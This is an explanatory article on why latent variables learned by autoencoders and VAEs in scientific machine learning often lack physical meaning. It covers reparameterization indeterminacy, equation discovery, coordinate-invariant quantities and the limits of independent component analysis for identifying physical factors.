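# Why Learned Latent Variables in Scientific Machine Learning Often Lack Physical Meaning, and How Their Interpretability Is Assessed

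## What is a learned latent variable, and what would make it physical?

A learned latent variable is one of the few numbers into which a trained neural network compresses a measurement or a simulation. Scientists train such networks on flow fields, microscope images and videos, often hoping that the numbers will be physical quantities, such as a temperature or an angle. Often they are not, and much of the research on the subject concerns why this happens and how to tell.

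*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used video of a swinging pendulum in which each frame holds 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three color channels). Mechanics needs only two numbers to describe the pendulum's state, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity. These are state variables, meaning that their present values determine the later motion. A still picture shows where the arm is but not how fast it is moving, so Chen and colleagues gave their network pairs of consecutive frames. Kinetic and potential energy could almost replace angle and angular velocity, but both energies are the same on the left of the swing as on the right. A network that compresses the video into two numbers might produce the angle and angular velocity, the energies, or some mixture not found in any textbook.

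### Encoder, decoder and loss

The usual tool is the autoencoder, a pair of networks that one trains together. The encoder $e$ turns an observation $x$, a long list of numbers, into a code $z = e(x)$, a short list whose entries are the latent variables. The decoder $d$ turns the code back into an approximate observation $\hat{x} = d(z)$. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the reconstruction loss small:

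$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \| x_m - d(e(x_m)) \|^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of observations, and the double bars with the square denote the sum of squared differences over all entries of $x_m$. The loss depends on the code only through the reconstructed observation, so no term favors latent variables that are angles. Chen and colleagues began with a similar scheme, in which the decoder produces the next pair of frames instead of the input pair.

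Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, changed the encoder's output from a point to a probability distribution. In their variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives for each observation a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over codes, and the decoder gives for each code a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ over observations; $\phi$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of the two networks. A third distribution, the prior $p(z)$, stays fixed, and is normally a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each latent variable separately. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

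$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the true observation, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed variance $\tau^2$, this term is the autoencoder's loss (the squared reconstruction error) times $-1/(2\tau^2)$, plus a constant.

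The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the encoder's distribution coincides with the prior and positive otherwise. When the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent variable $j$, it has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The divergence term penalizes latent variables for carrying information about the observations. A latent variable with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every observation adds nothing to the divergence, but it carries no information because its distribution is the same for every input. To tell observations apart, the means have to differ between them, and moving a mean away from zero increases the divergence. The smaller the variance $\tau^2$, the more divergence a given gain in reconstruction accuracy will justify.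 Without the divergence term, the spreads $\sigma_j$ would shrink toward zero and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder.

### The linear ancestor

Long before anyone trained autoencoders on flow fields, fluid dynamicists compressed them with proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which Lumley brought into turbulence research. Statisticians know the same method as principal component analysis (PCA), and *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) lists several more names for it from other fields. It approximates an observation as an average plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

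$$x \approx \bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{P} a_i \varphi_i, \qquad a_i = \varphi_i^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average over all observations. The patterns $\varphi_i$, called modes, are orthogonal and have unit length, and the amplitude $a_i$ is the amount of mode $i$ in a given observation. The first mode accounts for as much of the variance as any single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For a velocity field, this ranks the modes by how much turbulent kinetic energy they contain.

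Pissarski, Murcia Leon and Andersen (2026), in *A Priori Estimation of the Non-Linear Compression Potential*, write POD as an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both matrix multiplications, so the amplitudes are its latent variables. No other linear method with the same number of variables has a smaller total squared error. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, explains that training a linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA but not the same axes within it, and that the resulting latent variables are correlated and in no particular order. PCA's axes come from an extra rule that the coordinates be uncorrelated and sorted by variance. Minimizing the reconstruction error does not impose that rule, so even in this simplest case a good reconstruction does not determine the individual variables.

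Neural networks improve on PCA where the data lie on a curved surface. Points along a helix need three linear coordinates, but a single number, the distance along the wire, can locate each of them. Flow past a cylinder is somewhat similar, because the wake sheds vortices in a regular alternation and the flow field repeatedly returns to the same states. In *Nonlinear mode decomposition with convolutional neural networks for fluid dynamics* (2019), an autoencoder with two latent variables reconstructed such a wake with a lower error than POD, and each of its two nonlinear modes contained several POD modes. But Pissarski and colleagues cite comparisons in which a conventional autoencoder barely beat POD on turbulent channel flow, where motions of many sizes coexist. They propose a test, based on the local geometry of the data points, that engineers can use before any training to judge whether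 the nonlinear method is likely to be worth the extra effort.

### How many latent variables?

The designer chooses the latent dimension, which is the number of latent variables. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables that can describe the data without loss. It is two for the pendulum and four for a double pendulum, which has two arms.

Chen and colleagues tried to find the intrinsic dimension by shrinking the latent dimension until reconstruction failed. Predictions broke down while the latent dimension was still well above the true number of state variables, because training no longer converged to a good solution. They therefore kept the first network's latent dimension large and measured the dimension of the set of points that its codes formed. On a surface of dimension $D$, the number of neighbors within a small distance $r$ of any point grows as $r^D$, so doubling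 the distance quadruples the count on a two-dimensional surface. They then trained a second autoencoder, with exactly the measured latent dimension, on the first one's codes.

Such estimates are accurate for simple systems but less reliable for harder ones. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) trained a VAE with a penalty on latent codes that change abruptly over time. They estimated 2.17 dimensions for the single pendulum and 6.00 for an elastic pendulum, whose true dimension is six. When they reran the method of Chen and colleagues, they got 4.46 for the elastic pendulum, and a latent code sized to match that estimate would be too small to hold the state.

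Other groups start with more latent variables than they expect to need and check which go unused. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves, *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose architecture favors codes that fill only a few directions of the latent space. The singular values of the codes, which measure the spread along each direction, drop sharply after the last direction in use. *Revealing Low-Dimensional Structure in 2D Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities via Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling* (2025) takes a more manual approach to the mixing that follows when a shock wave hits the boundary between two fluids. The modelers began with ten latent variables, cut them to six to match the number of active wave shapes on the boundary, and settled on three because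 several of the six stayed constant in time.

The best latent dimension can also be higher or lower than the intrinsic one. It can be higher because of the geometry of the possible states. For example, a wheel's angle is one variable, but it jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 after a full turn, and no single continuous variable can give every position of the wheel a unique label. Two variables can, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the rim. *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) proves that if the solutions of a system of differential equations form a set of dimension $a$, an exact code needs at most $2a + 1$ latent variables. The extra variables make physical interpretation harder, because a code with two variables for one angle cannot match the list of state variables one to one.

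The latent dimension can be lower than the intrinsic dimension when the discarded directions do not matter for the task. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), two latent variables describe the outlines of droplets, although the outlines vary in more than two ways. Raising the latent dimension to the estimated intrinsic dimension brought no measurable improvement on any of three tasks. A two-variable code that works is therefore weak evidence that the system itself has only two variables.

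### What scientists want codes for

Learned latent variables are most commonly used to speed up simulation. A full flow simulation may take too much computation to repeat for every candidate wing shape or controller setting. Della Pia, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Autoencoders Versus Numerical Analysis–Informed Manifold Learning for Navier–Stokes Flows*, describe the reduced-order model as three steps: embed the flow field in a low-dimensional latent space, learn how the latent variables evolve in time, and lift the result back to a full flow field. The engineer wants the final flow field, so the latent variables can be anything that makes the time step accurate.

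Materials scientists look for order parameters in latent codes. An order parameter is a quantity whose value indicates which phase a material is in, as magnetization does for a magnet. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino, 2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues, who trained a VAE on arrangements of atoms in alloys and derived from its code a quantity that behaves as an order parameter for the transition between order and disorder.

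The most ambitious use of latent variables is to discover a system's state variables, as in the pendulum videos, or the equations that govern them. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) fits a system's rate of change with a few terms from a library of candidate functions. Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, explains that SINDy needs an autoencoder because equations that are short in one set of coordinates can be long in another, and the measured variables may be the wrong ones. A SINDy autoencoder searches for the coordinates and the short equations at the same time.

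Some of these uses require more of the individual variable than others. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that a fast substitute for an existing simulation needs little internal transparency if its users know, from the original physics or from careful tests, where they can trust it. A claimed discovery, in their view, needs both a structure that people can follow and a link to existing knowledge. An order parameter falls somewhere in between, because it must track the phase reliably but can do so before anyone has a theory of it. Interpretability also has a practical benefit, according to Tognaccini and colleagues, because once separate latent variables represent separate physical effects, an engineer can use the decoder to change one effect and leave the others alone.

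### Contains, equals, uses

Physicists disagree on what "interpretable" means, and *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) sorts interpretations along five axes. A narrower working definition is enough for a single latent variable, which is physical if one can state a simple map between it and a quantity that has a role in a theory or a measurement. That quantity may be a physical parameter, which someone sets in advance, such as the angle at which a wing meets the air, or a physical response, which results from the physics, such as drag. Whether the quantity must already have a name is also disputed.

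That definition needs both the words "state" and "simple". Suppose a decoder rebuilds every frame of the pendulum video perfectly. Then anyone can compute the angle from the code by decoding it and measuring the picture with a protractor. The same method works for any quantity that the frames determine, with any perfect code, however tangled. If the definition allowed every map, every good code would count as physical, and the word would no longer distinguish one good code from another.

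People who call a code physical may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. One is that the code contains the quantity, meaning that some function of the latent variables returns it. Chen and colleagues tested this on the single pendulum by training a small five-layer network to compute physical quantities from the two latent variables. The error was about 6 degrees for the angle and about 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. From the first two principal components of the larger, 64-number code, the error in the angle was 63 degrees. The two latent variables therefore hold the state far better than a linear summary of the same size. But a five-layer network can recover a quantity even when the code represents it in a complicated way, so its success is little evidence of how simply the code represents the quantity.

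It is a much stronger claim that one latent variable equals the quantity. A network has no units, so equality here has to allow for a constant factor and an offset, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The pendulum code of Zhang and colleagues shows the gap. Its variables are smooth in time, and a search for a short formula succeeded in expressing the first of them, $z_0$, through the angle $\theta$ and six fitted constants, $c_1$ to $c_6$:

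$$z_0 = \left(c_1 - c_2\sin(\theta + c_3)\right)\sin(2\theta - c_4) - c_5\sin\theta - c_6$$

This is an achievement, since no such formula fitted the codes from the older method. But the expression repeats after each full turn, so over a whole circle nearly every value of $z_0$ belongs to at least two angles, and the other latent variable is needed to tell them apart. The code contains the angle, but neither latent variable equals it. An intermediate case between a code containing a quantity and one latent variable equalling it is when a linear map recovers the quantity from several latent variables together. Tognaccini and colleagues found this for thin airfoils, where the axes of the code changed with every training run, but a weighted sum of the two latent variables gave the angle of attack each time.

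The last claim is that the model uses the quantity, meaning that the decoder's output depends on it in the way the physics does. Recovering a quantity from a code cannot establish this. Chen and colleagues could also recover the pendulum's energy from their two variables, but energy is a function of angle and angular velocity, so any code that holds those two also holds the energy, whether or not the decoder uses energy itself. Testing for use requires intervening on the code by shifting it so that the supposed quantity changes by a known amount, decoding it, and checking that the picture changes as it should. Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, describe a related property called completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual operation. They warn that even a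 faithful account of a model is not yet a causal account of the phenomenon.

A latent variable that the decoder uses need not equal a physical quantity either. In POD, the decoder depends on every amplitude by construction, and changing one amplitude adds or removes exactly one pattern from the flow. Each latent variable has a clear effect, but the amplitude of the seventh mode need not correspond to anything a fluid dynamicist would otherwise measure or name.

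## Why does accurate reconstruction not determine the latent variables?

Suppose an autoencoder with encoder $e$ and decoder $d$ reconstructs the pendulum video well. Now choose any invertible function $\varphi$, meaning one that turns each code into another code and whose effect a second function, $\varphi^{-1}$, exactly undoes. Build a new encoder that runs the old one and then applies $\varphi$, and a new decoder that applies $\varphi^{-1}$ and then runs the old one:

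$$\tilde e(x) = \varphi(e(x)), \qquad \tilde d(z) = d(\varphi^{-1}(z))$$

For every observation $x$, the new pair gives

$$\tilde d(\tilde e(x)) = d\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(e(x)))\big) = d(e(x))$$

Suppose we apply an invertible function to the latent variables of a trained autoencoder, then apply its inverse before decoding. The new autoencoder produces the same reconstructions, pixel for pixel, so it has exactly the same loss but different latent variables. If the original latent variables were the angle and the angular velocity, the new ones can be any invertible mixture of them, and minimizing the loss does not favor either set.

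More data would not help, because the two autoencoders agree on every possible observation. Xi (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Latent Variable Models*, develops a general theory of this problem and points out that its importance depends on how the model is used. In one of Xi's examples, a model compresses the activity of thousands of genes in a cell into ten latent factors. If the factors are only inputs to a classifier, any code that represents the cells well will do. But if one factor seems to track cell size, another equally accurate code could give the same cell a different size, even though the cell has only one.

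### How much freedom the loss leaves

In a linear autoencoder, $\varphi$ can be any invertible affine map, which multiplies the code by an invertible matrix and adds a constant shift. *Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that every such map turns one optimal solution into another. With $n$ latent variables, the matrix and shift contain $n^2 + n$ numbers that the loss does not determine, which is 6 for two latent variables and 110 for ten. The extra rules of PCA normally determine everything except the signs of the axes.

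Nonlinear networks have this same linear freedom. Most encoders end with a matrix multiplication and most decoders begin with one, so we can multiply the change into the encoder's last matrix and its inverse into the decoder's first without changing the other layers. Cain (2026) proves in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that, for any hidden layer $h$ that feeds a weight matrix $W$, replacing $h$ by $Dh$ and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged for every invertible matrix $D$.

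Flexible networks can also bend the code. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves that one can add any smooth function of some latent variables to the others without changing the distribution of the observations. For the pendulum, with angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, one could replace $\omega$ by

$$v = \omega + c\,\sin\theta$$

where $c$ is any constant. The decoder only has to subtract $c\sin\theta$ before it draws the picture. The new variable $v$ changes when the arm moves to a different angle, even if its velocity stays the same. Any other smooth function could take the place of $c\sin\theta$, so no finite list of numbers describes all the possible codes. In practice a network of fixed size can express only some of them, and a penalty on its weights makes some cheaper than others. But a code that is easy for a network to compute need not be one that appears in mechanics.

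The divergence term of a VAE removes part of this freedom. Doubling a latent variable, for example, would move its distribution away from the prior and raise the divergence. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) proves that any map leaving the prior unchanged also leaves both terms of the VAE's objective unchanged. The mutual information between observation and code (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) stays the same too. With two latent variables and the usual bell-curve prior, such maps include rotations and twists that rotate each point by an angle depending on its distance from the center. The theorem assumes that the encoder can output whatever distribution the map produces. A standard VAE encoder outputs only bell curves aligned with the axes, which a twist would bend out of shape, so it has less freedom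 than the theorem allows.

Training a code to predict does not determine the latent variables either. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) describes a method whose objective is the mutual information between two codes. Any smooth invertible change of the codes leaves the mutual information unchanged, and the Gaussian prior fixes little more than their overall scale and center. The paper attributes the problem to mechanics itself, where the space of possible states has no preferred coordinates.

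### Energies in place of angles

The argument covers only invertible maps, and it is easy to mistake a map for an invertible one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the non-uniqueness of state variables by saying that either angle and angular velocity or kinetic and potential energy can describe a single pendulum. For an arm of length $\ell$ with a mass $m$ at its end, under gravity $g$, the energies are

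$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}m\ell^2\omega^2, \qquad V = mg\ell\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The energies depend on $\theta$ only through its cosine and on $\omega$ only through its square, so they do not determine the sign of either. Each pair of energies generally corresponds to four states, one for each combination of side and direction. It corresponds to two states when the arm is at a turning point or passing through the bottom, and to one when the arm hangs at rest.

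The energies are equivalent to the angle and angular velocity only locally. The map from $(\theta, \omega)$ to $(K, V)$ scales small areas by $m^2 g \ell^3\,|\omega \sin\theta|$, which is positive whenever the arm is moving and not vertical. If we know that the arm is on the right and moving right, the energies determine its state. But a swinging pendulum passes through all four combinations of side and direction in every period, and the energies alone do not distinguish them.

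A decoder that received only the energies would have to produce four different pairs of frames from the same two numbers. The output that minimizes squared error is the average of those pairs, which shows a faint arm on each side of the vertical. The energies also do not determine their own future, because the potential energy is rising in two of the four states and falling in the other two. They are therefore not state variables in the strict sense, and a network that reconstructs the video accurately cannot use them as its whole code. Total energy and the fraction of the swing completed would be sufficient for any pendulum that is swinging back and forth.

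Accurate reconstruction thus rules out only codes that merge distinguishable states, so the latent variables could still be the angle paired with $v$ or any other code that keeps those states apart.

### The equations change with the code

If reconstruction cannot choose among the remaining codes, the equations of motion might. In the usual variables, a frictionless pendulum obeys $d\theta/dt = \omega$ and $d\omega/dt = -(g/\ell)\sin\theta$. In terms of $\theta$ and $v$, the same motion obeys

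$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = v - c\sin\theta, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta + c\cos\theta\,(v - c\sin\theta)$$

The equations in $v$ are longer than those in $\omega$, so a search for short equations, as in a SINDy autoencoder, would favor $\omega$. But several codes can have short equations.

Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, discuss a substance that spreads by diffusion along a line. In suitable units its density at position $x$ and time $t$ is proportional to $\exp(-x^2/t)$, a bell curve whose variance grows in proportion to time. A single number describes the curve at each moment. They take it to be $Z = 1/t$, which is the inverse variance up to a constant factor, and since $dZ/dt = -1/t^2$, it obeys $dZ/dt = -Z^2$. The chain rule of calculus gives the equation for any other choice of variable:

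| Latent variable | Physical meaning, up to constants | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | inverse variance | $dZ/dt = -Z^2$ |
| $1/Z$ | variance | $d(1/Z)/dt = 1$ |
| $u = \ln Z$ | logarithm of the inverse variance | $du/dt = -\exp(u)$ |

All three equations describe the same spreading, and each has a single term on the right, so a penalty on the number of terms favors none of them. The number of terms an equation needs also depends on the library of candidate functions. Chung and colleagues use only polynomials for the dynamics and acknowledge that this library may not express other functions concisely. A polynomial search could find the equation for $Z$ or for $1/Z$, but it would need many terms to approximate the one for $u$.

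The same equation can also come from different physics. Chung and colleagues simulated 70 particles that stick together in clusters, and found that the share of clusters with $k$ particles is roughly proportional to $\exp(-Zk)$, with $dZ/dt$ again proportional to $-Z^2$. Here $1/Z$ is approximately the mean cluster size once the clusters are large. The latent equation alone does not show whether $Z$ describes a spreading substance or growing clusters. Chung and colleagues distinguish the two by fitting a second formula that relates $Z$ to the data, which depends on $x^2$ for the diffusing substance and on $k$ for the clusters.

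With real networks, the choice among codes can decide whether a search finds any usable equation. Faraji and Belardinelli (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers*, trained twelve autoencoders on simulated flow past a cylinder, using three or four latent variables, shallow or deep networks, and three random starts for each design. The reconstruction errors all lay between 4.5% and 6.3%. Two shallow networks with three latent variables, which differed only in their random start, had errors of 5.636% and 5.637%, but one code was about 40% rougher in time, measured by how abruptly its slope changes.

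Faraji and Belardinelli then passed one code from each of the four designs, chosen in advance, to a pretrained network that proposes equations. Automatic checks tested whether each equation's solutions stayed bounded and oscillated with the right amplitude and frequency. Only one of the four codes led to an equation that passed, and that equation failed after they tuned its coefficients. An autoencoder they had trained before this comparison reconstructed the flow less accurately than eleven of the twelve, but it had the smoothest code of all, and its equation passed both before and after tuning.

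This comparison does not show that smoothness caused the success, since they tested only one code per design and had already used the extra autoencoder for their main result. With errors of around 5%, the codes may also differ in the information they retain, not only in their coordinates. But reconstruction error was a poor predictor of which code would yield an equation.

### Which differences should count?

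Anyone who compares a discovered equation with a known one has to decide which differences in coordinates to ignore. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, ignore affine ones. Their method, FLARE, learns a code and a short equation for systems under outside forcing, such as a pendulum that someone pushes. They count an equation as recovered if it matches the true one after a change of variables

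$$s = Az + b, \qquad \det(A) \neq 0$$

where $z$ is the learned code, $s$ the physical variables, $A$ a matrix and $b$ a shift. The condition on the determinant makes the map invertible.

Zhu and colleagues tested FLARE on three simulated systems, giving it only 64 nonlinear functions of each system's true variables. For a forced pendulum, the learned equation matched the true one directly, with nearly identical coefficients. For a Hopf oscillator, a standard model of a system that settles into a steady oscillation, the learned equation did not match term by term, but an affine change of variables approximately recovered the growth, rotation and saturation terms. The equations for a rotating rigid body also matched only after an affine change of variables, and after they converted the forcing back to its original units. They attribute these mismatches to the inherent non-uniqueness of latent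 representations and do not count them as failures.

Some restriction of this kind is necessary. By a classical theorem on differential equations, a smooth change of variables can turn any smooth system into steady motion along one axis near any state that is not at rest. The variance in the diffusion example is such a variable, because it grows at a constant rate of 1. If every smooth change of variables were acceptable, almost any two systems with the same number of variables would match locally, so a match would be uninformative.

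Treating latent variables as equivalent only when an affine map relates them is a convention. The inverse variance $Z$ and the variance $1/Z$ are not affine functions of each other, though both have one-term polynomial equations. A method that found the variance would fail this test if the reference equation were the one for $Z$, even though it had the physics right.

The test also requires the true variables. Zhu and colleagues had no reference equations for a heated plate, a robot arm and a building frame in an earthquake, so they evaluated FLARE on these systems by its predictions. The median error on new trajectories was 4.4% for the plate, 1.4% for the arm and 9.9% for the frame. These results support using the equations for prediction. But rewriting a latent equation in new variables and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from accurate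 predictions what the latent variables are.

### What survives a change of code

Scientists often read meaning into the geometry of a code, for example by treating two flows as similar when their codes lie close together. Cain measured how much these judgments depend on the choice of coordinates. After training a small network to classify handwritten digits, Cain multiplied a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer to compensate, so the predictions stayed identical. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, which measures the angle between them on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbors before and after the change. Of the images in either list, about 28% appeared in only one. In a network trained on photographs, the cosine similarities changed less, by 0.05, but the neighbor lists changed about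 as much. These networks are classifiers, but the same change can be made in any network where a weight matrix follows a hidden layer, which includes most autoencoders.

Accurate reconstruction also does not determine the numerical relation between a latent variable and a physical quantity. Tognaccini and colleagues make this point about a power law they fitted to one of their latent variables. Squaring the variable would double the exponent, but the variable would still change monotonically with the physical quantity.

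Other properties do not depend on the coordinates. When a latent equation is linear, $dz/dt = Mz$, changing coordinates by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $M$ into $AMA^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues and therefore the same oscillation frequencies and rates of growth or decay. Chung and colleagues simulated a population of neurons whose firing followed a hidden oscillation in two variables. They had to align the learned trajectories with the true ones by an affine map, but they could compare the eigenvalues directly. The learned equation had eigenvalues of ±0.9488i, and the true one had ±0.9487i.

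Researchers can also restrict the freedom in choosing latent variables, then look for properties that the remaining freedom does not change. Jimenez, Mayboroda and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Embeddings of PDE Solution Families*, trained a network to solve the Burgers equation, a simple model of nonlinear waves with viscosity, from many starting conditions at once. The network learns 20 shared latent functions and combines them with different weights for each starting condition. Principal components would normally be unreliable here, since stretching one latent axis makes it dominate the variance. Jimenez and colleagues discouraged such stretching by adding a penalty that pushes the sets of weights to be orthogonal. The remaining changes of basis then do not affect how much each band of spatial frequencies contributes to each principal component, and independent trainings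 reproduce these contributions.

Even distance has a version that survives. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) measures it by how far the decoded observation moves when the code moves. If $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small step $\delta z$ in the code changes the output by $J\,\delta z$, which has squared length

$$\delta z^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta z$$

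Under a reparameterization $\varphi$ with derivative matrix $J_\varphi$, the step becomes $J_\varphi\,\delta z$ and the decoder's derivative becomes $J J_\varphi^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the length stays the same. Angles and volumes defined in this way are also invariant. The paper shows that ordinary straight-line distance between codes has no such guarantee unless one forces the decoder to have zero curvature. The invariant distance still depends on how one compares observations, so drawing the pendulum's arm in a brighter color would increase the distance.

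Invariant quantities cannot show which latent variable is the angle. The decoded distance, for example, is the same whether the latent variables are the angle and angular velocity or any invertible transformation of them. Identifying the angle requires a criterion that depends on the coordinates, and that criterion must come from an assumption about the variables or from a measurement of the angle itself.

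## Can statistical independence pick out the physical variables?

Many researchers have taken statistical independence to be that assumption. Engineers who simulate the flow over a wing often draw the airspeed and the angle of attack independently for each run, so knowing one gives no information about the other. If a latent code mixed the two, its variables would seem bound to share information. By this reasoning, a network that finds independent latent variables has found the speed and the angle.

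Statistical independence can identify the underlying factors when the observations are linear mixtures of them, with one exception. For nonlinear mixtures, such as flow fields and videos, it cannot do so without a further assumption.

### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each observation is $x = As$, where the entries of $s$, called the sources, are independent of each other and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. It aims to recover the sources from $x$ alone.

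Take two sources, each equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, and two sensors that record their sum and their difference:

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_1 - s_2$$

The readings are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA cannot single out any particular axes. But the readings are not independent. If $x_1 = 2$, both sources must equal 1 and $x_2$ must be 0, whereas if $x_1 = 0$, $x_2$ can take any value between −2 and 2. Rotating the axes removes this dependence only when each axis lines up with one source.

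Comon proved in 1994 that independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the sources up to their order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian, as *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024), which uses ICA to separate economic shocks, traces this to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables cannot be independent if they share a non-Gaussian variable.

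ICA programs usually begin by whitening the data, a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. After whitening, the only mixing left to undo is a rotation. The program searches for the rotation that makes each coordinate as non-Gaussian as possible, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

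Gaussian sources are the exception. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to $\exp(-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation gives another independent pair. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) describe this as an old problem in statistics and point out that a standard VAE has the same problem because it gives every latent variable a Gaussian prior.

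### Nonlinear mixtures

A decoder that draws a flow field is not a matrix, so the corresponding problem is nonlinear ICA, in which $x = F(s)$ for an unknown smooth and invertible function $F$. In 1952 Darmois gave a construction that rules out a general solution, and the two sensors above are enough to show it. For a given $x_1$, the difference $x_2$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-(2-|x_1|)$ and $2-|x_1|$. Now define

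$$y = \frac{x_2}{2-|x_1|}$$

The new variable $y$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ and $y$ are independent. Together they determine both readings. Yet $x_1$ is still the sum of the two sources, and $y$ also mixes them.

The same trick works for almost any pair of variables. One keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with the probability, given $x_1$, of a value no larger than the observed $x_2$. This probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. With more variables, one repeats the step, conditioning each time on all the variables already treated. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that any observed variable could then count as an independent component, which is absurd.

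Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* how to construct families of solutions with independent latent variables. If the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. Assuming non-Gaussian sources does not help, because one can transform each latent variable separately to give it any distribution.

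### Keeping the distribution and mixing every factor

Even if the latent variables are independent and have the distributions that the engineer chose for the speed and the angle, they may not correspond to the speed and the angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged and make every new variable depend on every old one.

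Suppose the engineer draws angles evenly between 0 and 10 degrees and speeds evenly between 100 and 200 meters per second. The proof turns each factor into a Gaussian variable, rotates the result and then retraces its steps. For a run at 9 degrees and 150 meters per second, with a rotation of 45 degrees, the numbers are:

| Step | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors | 9° | 150 m/s |
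| Fraction of runs with a smaller value | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Point on the bell curve with that fraction below it | 1.28 | 0 |
| After the rotation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Back to fractions | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Back to the original scales | 8.2° | 182 m/s |

After the third row, the two variables are independent standard Gaussians across all runs, and a rotation does not change that distribution. Undoing the earlier steps therefore recovers exactly the engineer's distribution. A run at 5 degrees and 150 meters per second keeps the same values. But if the engineer raises only the angle, from 5 to 9 degrees, the new "speed" rises by 32 meters per second although the air is no faster.

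A decoder that first inverts the whole map produces the same flow fields with the same probabilities, so no method that receives only the flow fields can tell the two sets of variables apart. The theorem is consistent with linear ICA because the map is nonlinear unless the original factors were Gaussian, and a nonlinear map followed by a matrix is not a linear mixture.

Locatello and colleagues concluded that a method needs built-in preferences about both models and data to find the true factors. Existing training methods have such preferences, but experiments were needed to determine whether they were sufficient.

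### The 2019 experiment

At the time, the leading methods were VAEs with a modified objective, such as the β-VAE, which increases the weight of the divergence term. Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 networks, covering six methods at six regularization strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image data sets. All used the same architecture with ten latent variables. The images showed simple objects and came with labels for factors such as position and orientation, so the researchers could score how well each code separated these factors.

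On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a bad setting and a good seed scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed.

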